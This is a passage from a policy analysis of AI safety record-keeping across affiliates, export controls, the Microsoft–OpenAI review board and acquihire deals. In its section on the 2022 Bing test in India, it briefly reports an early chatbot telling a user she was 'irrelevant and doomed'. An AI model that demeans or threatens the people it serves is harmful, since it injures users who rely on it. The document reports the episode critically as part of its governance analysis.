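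The state laws cover control exercised "directly or indirectly", but the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, defines affiliates only by control *through an intermediary*. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A and B might count as affiliates if their parent is the "intermediary" between them, but the wording is awkward. If they are not affiliates, B has no revenue to count and cannot be a large frontier developer. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by copying the states' definition.

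### What records the laws require

These laws mostly require documents that explain a developer's policies or describe a finished model. None of them requires a log of development activity like the one Ojewale and colleagues describe.

| Law | Documents the developer must produce | What it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Information removed from published documents, for five years |
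| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus an ownership statement | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an outside auditor's report | The same, plus the full audit report until five years after the model's use ends |
| EU, AI Act | Technical documentation for each model, and incident reports | An up-to-date version of the documentation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Similar to Illinois, with further assessments of the largest developers | Similar to Illinois |

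The EU comes closest to requiring a log. The AI Act requires technical documentation that describes how the provider trained and tested the model, what data it used, and how much computing power and time training took. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see it. But a provider may write this description after the work ends and revise it later, so it is not a tamper-evident log. It also covers only models subject to the Act, so an abandoned training run need not appear anywhere.

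Auditors in Illinois, and auditors and assessors under the FRONTIER Act, would have a right to see relevant records. The assessors' reports would also have to describe any limits on what they could see. These rights help only if the records exist. If A and B never wrote down how they divided the training, an auditor could criticise the developer's controls but could not reconstruct every decision. Audits in Illinois and under the federal bill must at least consider how contractors, as well as employees, carry out the developer's policies.

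### Reasons for a narrow scope, and the case for a wider one

The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to inform the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Representative Scott Franklin made a similar argument for the federal bill, praising it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) for not regulating every AI developer the same way.

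Fixed thresholds also have a practical advantage, because a company can work out before it starts training whether the law will apply. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A broad standard such as "significant involvement in development" would do badly on all three criteria.

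Critics of narrow rules worry about models below the thresholds and work divided between companies. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a dangerous model may eventually need far fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass more laws. For divided work, Casper and colleagues propose counting formal partners as one developer, which would bring all of A's and B's training into one total.

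The legislators' reasons are better arguments for a high threshold than for leaving out a large developer's affiliates. Regulation is burdensome for a start-up because it has few resources for compliance. But A and B belong to a group that earns $2 billion a year, and their parent can order them to share their records. Requiring the group to document all the training that went into a covered model would not impose duties on any independent small company. Partnerships between separate companies are a harder case, because a small firm that supplied a little training data might have to share its records with a much larger partner. Legislators could limit that burden by asking such a firm only for records of its work on the covered model.

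## Overseas subsidiaries and rented chips: the US export-control affiliates rule

California's SB 53 leaves the courts to decide when one company controls another. In September 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department instead set a threshold of 50% ownership for deciding whether a limit on selling American technology to a foreign company also covers that company's subsidiaries.

### The Entity List and the separate subsidiary

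The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that American officials believe have acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A seller usually needs a licence to send them goods that fall under American export rules, and officials refuse most requests. The restriction also applies to resales abroad, such as those by a dealer in Singapore who resells American chips. The list began in 1997 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department has broadened it since.

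Until 2025, a listing covered only the named company and any part of it that was not legally distinct. The restriction applied to a branch office, even one trading under another name, but not to a separately incorporated subsidiary unless officials listed it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, explains in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) why it wanted to abandon this standard. A listed company could set up a new company abroad and buy through it. The Bureau then had to find the new company and publish another rule naming it, and by then the owner could have set up another one.

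### How the 50% rule adds up stakes

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company in which listed entities hold at least 50%, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". If those owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply. The Bureau took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

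| Listed owners' stakes in an unlisted company | Total | Do the restrictions apply automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| 35% and 15% | 50% | Yes |
| 49% and 1% | 50% | Yes |
| 49%, with the right to appoint most of the board | 49% | No |

The second row is the Bureau's own example, which continues down a chain of ownership. If that company owns half of another company, the restrictions also cover the second company, even though the listed owners' combined share of it is only 25% (half of 50%). The rule tests each link separately instead of multiplying the percentages.

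The owner in the last row stays below the threshold no matter how much control its stake gives it. Officials can still list the company by name, and exporters must treat a large minority stake, shared directors or other signs of control as a "red flag" that calls for further checks. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but cannot find out how much, must resolve the question, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping. It can be liable for an unlawful sale even if it made an honest mistake.

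The rule applies only to foreign companies. The law firm Wiley's *Commerce Expands EAR End User Controls with New 50 Percent Rule* notes that the rule does not cover an American company with a listed owner.

### What a 50% rule would have done at Enron

Enron's 3% test set a minimum for outside investment, while the Affiliates Rule sets a maximum for restricted owners' share. Under either test, a company can work out in advance whether a deal will pass and adjust it accordingly. A restricted company with a wholly owned subsidiary worth $100 million could sell 51% of it to a friendly investor for $51 million. If the company also lent the investor the money and kept a right to buy the shares back, little would have changed except its ownership percentage.

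A 50% ownership rule would have given odd results at Enron. Enron and CalPERS contributed equal amounts to JEDI, so if their shares matched their contributions, the rule would have covered JEDI from 1993, including the years when Enron was right to leave JEDI's debt out of its accounts. The rule would not have covered Chewco, because Enron owned none of it, even though Enron guaranteed its loans.

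The power test that FASB adopted in 2009 can be broader or narrower than an ownership rule. A 49% owner that makes the important decisions and could lose a significant amount would have to consolidate the company. But if two listed firms held 30% and 25% as passive investors, and an outsider with the other 45% ran the business, neither listed firm would consolidate the business, although the Affiliates Rule would restrict it. Meta's 20% stake in Hyperion is far below 50%, but Meta will direct all the computing there unless it sublets.

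### Six weeks in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, after only six weeks in operation. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. So in early December 2026, a legally distinct subsidiary was again outside its parent's listing.

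Trade diplomacy was the reason for the suspension. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments, and China extended a concession of its own for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspension is therefore poor evidence that a 50% threshold fails. There is also little evidence that the threshold works, because a temporary licence let some sales to affiliates continue throughout the six weeks the rule was in force. The Bureau had asked the public whether the threshold should be lower, but has put off considering the replies until it next revises the rule.

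### Megaspeed and its sister companies

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that some of its chips went to China. According to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

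The alleged offence is diversion, meaning that chips sold for one place or user ended up with another, not buying the chips for use in Southeast Asia. Before November 2026, a seller generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that the listing does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia had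 found no violations. Nvidia has called the smuggling claims "debunked". The Justice Department was nonetheless still pursuing its criminal investigation in November 2026.

Singapore has separately been looking into whether anyone made false declarations when buying servers since February 2025, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). In late November 2026, a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) described advanced Nvidia chips that two Chinese firms had installed in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. That link does not establish that the chips passed through Megaspeed.

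With the Affiliates Rule on hold, officials had to list the seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand individually. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) identifies one of them, Speedmatrix, as Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. They may not all belong to Megaspeed, since ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes another, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Under the Affiliates Rule, listing the parent would have covered every foreign company in which it held at least a 50 percent stake. If Megaspeed set up a new subsidiary while the rule was suspended, the restrictions would not cover it until officials found and listed it.

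### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could use advanced chips without smuggling them. Its Malaysian subsidiary could not buy them without a licence, because the chip controls already depended on the location of a buyer's ultimate parent, but it could rent them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this gap to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. The Bureau confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore own the chips lawfully and sell time on them to a customer in Shanghai.

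Even a working Affiliates Rule would have done little about rented chips, since it widened the group of companies to which sellers could not send goods, and a company that rents chips in a data centre receives no goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with another rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

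"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, an older but widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 chips would need about ten years to reach the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 applies. The export rule therefore affects tenants far smaller than the developers the state AI laws cover.

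The Bureau anticipated that customers might split their rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if a network lets them share work as a single system. A Chinese company that rents 8 million units at each of two linked sites is over the limit, but it would seem to stay under if the sites were unconnected and had no other such customers.

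Morrison Foerster also calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the legality of past deals may remain in dispute. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face future restrictions on their supplies. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. This requirement reduces the damage a new, unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary could do, at least for advanced chips.

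### Identifying the customer, and who holds the records

The remote-access rule legally requires data centres to identify their customers and investigate whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A name and a billing address are not enough, because a customer in Singapore may have a parent company in Beijing. The requirement is already in force, though the Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

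These checks establish who the customer is and, to a limited extent, what it does with the chips. Use matters in one respect, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A data centre that relies on this exemption needs some evidence of what its customer is running, and the best evidence is usually in the customer's own files.

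| Party | Records it would normally hold | What those records would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Who bought how many chips | Where the chips are now, and who uses them |
| Data-centre owner | Which servers are in the building | Who rents them through a cloud company |
| Cloud provider | Which customer rented how many chips, and for how long | What the customer trained |
| Tenant | Which models it trained and how it tested them | Any work the tenant chose not to record |

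One company may fill several of these roles. In the Megaspeed case, investigators started with the seller's records and then checked in person, since an invoice cannot show that a chip is still where the buyer said it would be. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. A thorough count could support or undermine the allegation of diversion, but it would not show what any tenant trained on the chips that were there.

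A safety log needs the tenant's records, because the tenant decides what to train and test. The cloud provider's bills are still useful as an outside check. If a developer has logged 40 million chip-hours of rented computing but its providers billed it for 60 million, an auditor can tell that 20 million are unexplained, even without knowing what ran on them.

### The case for a fixed percentage

The main advantage of a 50% threshold is certainty. An exporter with a list of a customer's shareholders can apply it by adding up the relevant stakes, and two exporters with the same list will get the same answer. A control test would require exporters to read voting agreements, loan contracts and buy-back terms that a foreign customer has no obligation to show them. The Bureau expected the rule's costs to be modest because many companies already did the same calculation for Treasury sanctions. It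 estimated that applying the rule to the Entity List would produce about 170 more licence applications a year.

The Bureau admitted that its rule was harder to apply than a list of names, especially if the customer was privately held. Hidden owners are a serious weakness because the red flag for unknown ownership percentages helps only once the exporter knows that a listed company owns part of the customer. If a listed company puts its shares in the name of an employee's domestic partner, much as Kopper passed his interest in Chewco's limited partner to Dodson, the exporter may see no listed owner. Strict liability gives exporters a reason to look harder, but they may have no power to demand the documents they need.

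Lowering the ownership threshold to 25% would catch more minority owners, but a company determined to avoid the rule could then hold 24%. It would also restrict more businesses in which the listed owner has no real influence. The Bureau made the 50% threshold automatic and left officials free to list companies below it, which keeps most of the certainty of a fixed threshold except where control is in doubt.

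This argument for an ownership percentage is weaker for a developer's safety log. An exporter has to assess unfamiliar companies from limited information, so it needs a simple test. A developer knows which companies it directs, which agreements give it that power and whose chips it rents. If the developer must apply the test to itself and an auditor can ask for the contracts, there is less reason to use ownership as a proxy for control.

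## Microsoft and OpenAI: a safety process shared with a cloud partner

Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, supplies much of its computing power and runs its models in products such as the Bing search engine, but OpenAI does not direct it. The two companies set up a joint board to review models before release. But in 2022 Microsoft showed users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

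### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes this body, the Deployment Safety Board. The companies established its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. Reviewers also had to discover what the model could do. By late 2023 the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

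OpenAI's board could not switch off a model that Microsoft was running on its own computers. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, states that a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

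### The test in India

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chatbot in Bing. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the complaint the following February (Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*). According to a Microsoft forum post quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, the chatbot told a user during the Indian test that she was "irrelevant and doomed". The Microsoft representative answering questions on the forum seemed not to know what the chatbot was. Microsoft explained at the time that the tests had used earlier models.

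Microsoft launched the new Bing to a wider public in February 2023. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running on it for five weeks, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*. The confirmation did not establish which model the users in India had used.

The missing review became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI's governance team, described it to Kevin Roose of The New York Times (2024). Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first release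 of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its denial. Shaw said the company had found "after more research" that a "small flight" in Bing, meaning a test on a limited group of users, had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

Microsoft's denial had already spread to other publications. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the episode Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. The NZ Herald's copy of the Times article includes the denial but not the correction.

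### Confirmed facts and insiders' accounts

Microsoft has confirmed that it used an early GPT-4 without prior review. Its statement gave no dates or number of users. The forum complaint suggests that a test was under way by late November 2022, but it does not prove that GPT-4 wrote the rude replies, because the test mixed GPT-4's results with others.

Other parts of the story come from former insiders or from reporting based on their accounts. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, adds that Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not tell OpenAI's own board of directors about the test. It also says he told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements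 to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The claim that Microsoft acted against OpenAI's advice also comes from press reports, not from Microsoft's statement.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified about the test. Elon Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courthouse. She agreed that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. But according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think this model posed a huge risk. She was concerned that, before the technology became more powerful, the companies needed safety processes that people reliably followed.

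### Which company would hold which records

OpenAI trained the model, so it would presumably hold the training and test records, the date it gave Microsoft a particular version, and its own copy of the joint board's decisions. Microsoft ran Bing, so it would presumably have records of which version it installed, which users received it and when, and what filters it added. Users' conversations and complaints would also be on Microsoft's systems.

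The dates below are invented, apart from that of the forum complaint, but the order of events follows Microsoft's account.

| Date | OpenAI's log | Microsoft's log |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2022 | Sends version 7 to Microsoft | Receives version 7 |
| November 1, 2022 | No entry | Shows answers from version 7 to some users in India |
| November 23, 2022 | No entry | Receives a complaint about rude replies |
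| January 20, 2023 | Joint board approves version 7 | Joint board approves version 7 |

Every entry in OpenAI's log is true. A reader would see a transfer followed by an approval, as the process required, and a hash chain would pass verification. The reader would learn only from Microsoft's log that the model reached users 80 days before the approval.

OpenAI's log is complete if the rule that governs it covers only OpenAI's own deployments, because Microsoft carried out this one. If the rule covers every deployment of OpenAI's models, an entry has been missing since November 1. OpenAI may not have known about the test that day, but if Kokotajlo is right about how the board found out, OpenAI's representatives could have added the entry later.

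California's SB 53 would not clearly require either company to report a similar test today, even if the model were above the law's computing threshold. OpenAI could argue that the law's exception for development applied because it had supplied the model for Microsoft to develop Bing. Microsoft would have a good argument that it was not the developer because it had not trained the model.

### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

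Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their partnership twice since Kokotajlo spoke out. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a social mission as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) announced new terms the same day, several of which depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do anything a human can. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27, 2026.

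| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Microsoft remains "a major shareholder" |
| Models and products | Rights through 2032, with exclusivity until AGI | Rights through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Rights until 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that is sooner | Not mentioned |
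| Computing | OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Azure remains the primary cloud, but OpenAI can serve its products from any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Separate development | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with others | Not mentioned |

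Directions on Microsoft (2026) says that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether OpenAI achieves AGI. The Information (2026) put OpenAI's original obligation at 20% of revenue, or as much as $135 billion through 2030, and reported that the new deal would save it $97 billion. That would leave about $38 billion to pay.

Microsoft can still do what it did in India. Its rights cover model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its research rights also cover models that OpenAI intends only for internal use, so a model that OpenAI never releases could also have a history at Microsoft. Neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board.

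Microsoft may build on OpenAI's technology as well as use it, and it gained more AI researchers through a 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection. The October agreement limits how much computing Microsoft can use if it pursues AGI with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI has declared AGI, but the limits are far above the size of the systems that trained leading models at the time. The record of a model that Microsoft built this way would begin in OpenAI's log and continue in Microsoft's.

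Because OpenAI can use other clouds, more companies may hold part of its history. Amazon, for example, planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI in connection with a cloud deal. A review board shared only with Microsoft might not hear about a test that Amazon ran.

### Why Microsoft does not consolidate OpenAI

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to June 2026, calls OpenAI "our equity method investment". American companies generally use the equity method if they have significant influence over another company without controlling it, and the rules presume such influence if they hold at least 20% of the votes. The investor lists its stake as a single asset, as Meta does with Hyperion, and adjusts the asset's value for its share of the other company's profits and losses.

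Suppose an investor pays $10 billion for 27% of a start-up, which then loses $4 billion in a year. The investor records its share of the loss, $1.08 billion, and reduces the value of its stake to $8.92 billion. Enron accounted for its stake in JEDI the same way.

Microsoft recorded net losses of $4.8 billion on its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2025 and net gains of $6.5 billion the following year. The gains came mainly from a dilution gain, which can arise when a company issues shares to other investors at a high price, so they are not evidence that OpenAI had become profitable. For example, if an investor owns 32.5% of a company with net assets of $10 billion, its share of those assets is $3.25 billion. If other investors then contribute another $10 billion and its stake drops to 27%, its share rises to $5.4 billion (27% of $20 billion), and it records a gain of $2.15 billion.

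Microsoft's 27% stake does not give it a majority of the votes. If OpenAI is a variable interest entity, Microsoft would have to consolidate it only if Microsoft had both significant exposure and power over OpenAI's most important activities. Microsoft is exposed through its share of OpenAI's revenue and its funding commitment, which a commentary on its filings carried by Bubbles puts at $13 billion, with $11.8 billion paid by March 2026.

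It is much harder to show that Microsoft has power over OpenAI. Mohamed (2025) notes in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls OpenAI Group. Microsoft's licence lets it use what OpenAI makes, but does not let it decide which models OpenAI trains or what OpenAI charges for them.

The best argument for consolidation is that a company controlling a developer's supply of chips can limit what it trains. This argument weakened when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. The companies still depend heavily on each other. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. But a supplier can depend on a large customer without controlling it. Unlike Chewco, OpenAI also has a controlling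 owner independent of the company that excludes it from its accounts.

Microsoft's accounting therefore looks sound, but it is a poor guide to what belongs in a safety log. Microsoft controlled Bing, so it could run the test in India without controlling OpenAI. Consolidated accounts would have added OpenAI's debts to Microsoft's without showing which model Bing was using.

### Responsibility for a partner's release

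One view is that OpenAI should be responsible for what its partners do with its models. It knows how it trained a model and which tests the model failed, and it can withhold the weights until a partner accepts conditions. If its responsibility ended at the handover, it could learn from a partner's tests on the public without recording any of them. The joint board's remit reflected this view by covering downstream deployment.

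OpenAI had limited means of stopping Microsoft once Microsoft had the model. On the opposing view, Microsoft should answer for Bing because it chose the users and the timing and received the complaints. Microsoft accepted much of this responsibility for the public release. Microsoft (2023) published its own account of responsible AI in the new Bing, which it described as a Microsoft service that ran on technology from both companies. But a partner may know too little about a model to judge its risks, particularly if the developer is still testing it.

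The confirmed facts suggest that Microsoft was mainly responsible for the unreviewed test, since it gave users access to the model. OpenAI was responsible for the terms on which it supplied the model and for how it responded when it found out about the test. Even if Microsoft is held responsible for the test, OpenAI would still need to keep a record of it, because anyone investigating the model later would probably go to its developer first.

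### Using a partner's records to check a developer's log

Splitting records between two companies makes omissions possible, but it also lets an outside verifier compare them. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a second record kept outside the program exposed all 28 false records. Microsoft's files could be used to check OpenAI's in a similar way. Shaw did not explain what "more research" had involved, but Microsoft presumably found the answer in its own records or by asking the staff who had run the test.

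A verifier could match the logs by model version. OpenAI would record a fingerprint of the weights it sent, and Microsoft would record the fingerprint of the weights it installed. The verifier could then see whether a version was used before its approval. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, so Microsoft would also have to record which version it fine-tuned. The verifier would need dates, regions and numbers of users, but usually wouldn't need to read private conversations.

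Microsoft's Azure bills would be a further check, but they would not cover work on other clouds. The verifier would need a list of all OpenAI's suppliers, and those suppliers would need to know who their customers were.

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and could lose money if an investigation damaged the company. Its interests differ in part from OpenAI's because it also owns a stake in Anthropic, a rival developer, on which it recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft (2026)). But in the Indian case both companies had reasons to keep quiet, and the missing review became public only when a former employee disclosed it about a year and a half later. A verifier should therefore obtain each company's records directly, and an outsider should hold fingerprints of both logs taken at the time of the events. Otherwise the companies could agree on a common version before the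 verifier arrived.

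## Acquired teams and contractors: Inflection and Scale AI

Besides working with OpenAI, Microsoft also got outside AI expertise from the start-up Inflection. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired two Inflection founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with almost all of the start-up's staff. The hiring was part of a licence-and-hire deal, in which a company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up.

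Inflection, then two years old, trained its own AI models and ran Pi, a free chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. After the deal, the people who had trained and tested those models worked at Microsoft, while Inflection still owned the models and, presumably, most of the records.

### What moved to Microsoft

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reported that $620 million was for the licence and about $30 million was for Inflection's agreement to waive its legal rights over the hiring of most of its 70 employees. Hu and Varghese reported for Reuters that Inflection used the licence fee to pay some of its investors 1.5 times what they had put in. Investors usually receive such a payment when somebody buys the company.

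Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether the deal amounted to a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out the terms. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still license the same technology to others. Microsoft also increased a line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of the staff it had hired would help Inflection for a transition period.

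Inflection kept Pi and its intellectual property, appointed a new chief executive, and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips.

### How a team counted as an enterprise

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it does not have to be a company. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment, does not count as a merger, nor does ordinary recruitment. Without that limit, a regulator could treat a company's normal growth as a series of mergers.

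Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted, and some employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. It also pointed out that Inflection still controlled Pi's future.

The CMA looked at the substance of the deal. AI products go out of date quickly, so it considered the people who develop them the core of the business. Inflection's team arrived with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Microsoft could not have got this by hiring the same number of strangers. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how were enough to count as an enterprise, even without the licence.

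Two terms of the deal support this conclusion. Microsoft's job offers depended on Inflection first signing the waiver, which is hard to reconcile with independent resignations. Inflection also needed the transition agreement because its new staff required help from the people who had left.

There is less published evidence on whether the team continued Inflection's work inside Microsoft. The CMA relied on board papers and Suleyman's remarks to staff, but redacted most of their contents from the public version of its decision. It also had to find only that a merger "is or may be" the result, a lower standard than proof.

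The CMA still needed a second ground for reviewing the deal. Inflection's British turnover was too small to qualify, so the CMA used a test that applies when the combined business supplies at least 25% of a service. It estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of British web visits to chatbots, of which Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's in these figures, although the CMA (2025) later decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

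The CMA decided that it could review the deal, then cleared it in September 2024. Pi had few users and had struggled to keep them. Rivals saw little threat in its emotional skills and could copy any popular features. Inflection's product for businesses was still at an early stage. These were good reasons to expect little harm to competition, but they are irrelevant to safety, because a model with few users can still have dangerous abilities.

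### Later deals

Amazon made a similar deal with the start-up Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. Later deals involved much larger sums. The figures below come mainly from a letter from Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) to the US competition authorities, and from Dina's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026).

| Date | Companies | Reported sum | Legal form |
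|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Meta and Scale AI | $14.3 billion | Purchase of a 49% stake; chief executive and a few others hired |
| July 2025 | Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; two founders and research staff hired |
| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence; founder, president and other staff hired |
| August 2026 | Nvidia and Poolside | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | Non-exclusive licence; job offers to 109 staff; minority stake |

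Meta's deal is only a partial match because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. Nvidia invested $1 billion in Poolside at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, which implies a stake of about 7.7% ($1 billion of $13 billion). Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (a purchase made mainly to obtain staff).

The senators call such deals de facto mergers. They cite a federal rule that requires regulators to disregard any device for avoiding merger filings and judge a transaction by its substance. In March 2026 the top antitrust official at the Federal Trade Commission said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid those filings, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026).

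The Justice Department has been examining Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips. In *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, Stanciuc (2026) expects a case to be difficult because American merger law mostly concerns changes in who controls a company, and Nvidia's non-exclusive licence gave it no control over Groq. Nvidia has defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers.

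A start-up can remain valuable after another company hires much of its team. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, cites reports that about 80% of Groq's engineers moved to Nvidia and warns that the remaining company may be unable to compete. But investors, including Nvidia, valued that company at $3.5 billion in August 2026.

The legal form of Nvidia's deal matters for safety logs, whether or not Nvidia meant to avoid a merger review. A company that buys a start-up outright normally gets its files along with its people. In a licence-and-hire deal, the files stay with the start-up unless the contract provides otherwise, and the start-up may then be sold to another company. Google hired Windsurf's researchers, and Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest of Windsurf in the same month. An auditor who wanted to know what those researchers had tested in early 2025 might have to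 ask Cognition.

### What the hiring company's log would miss

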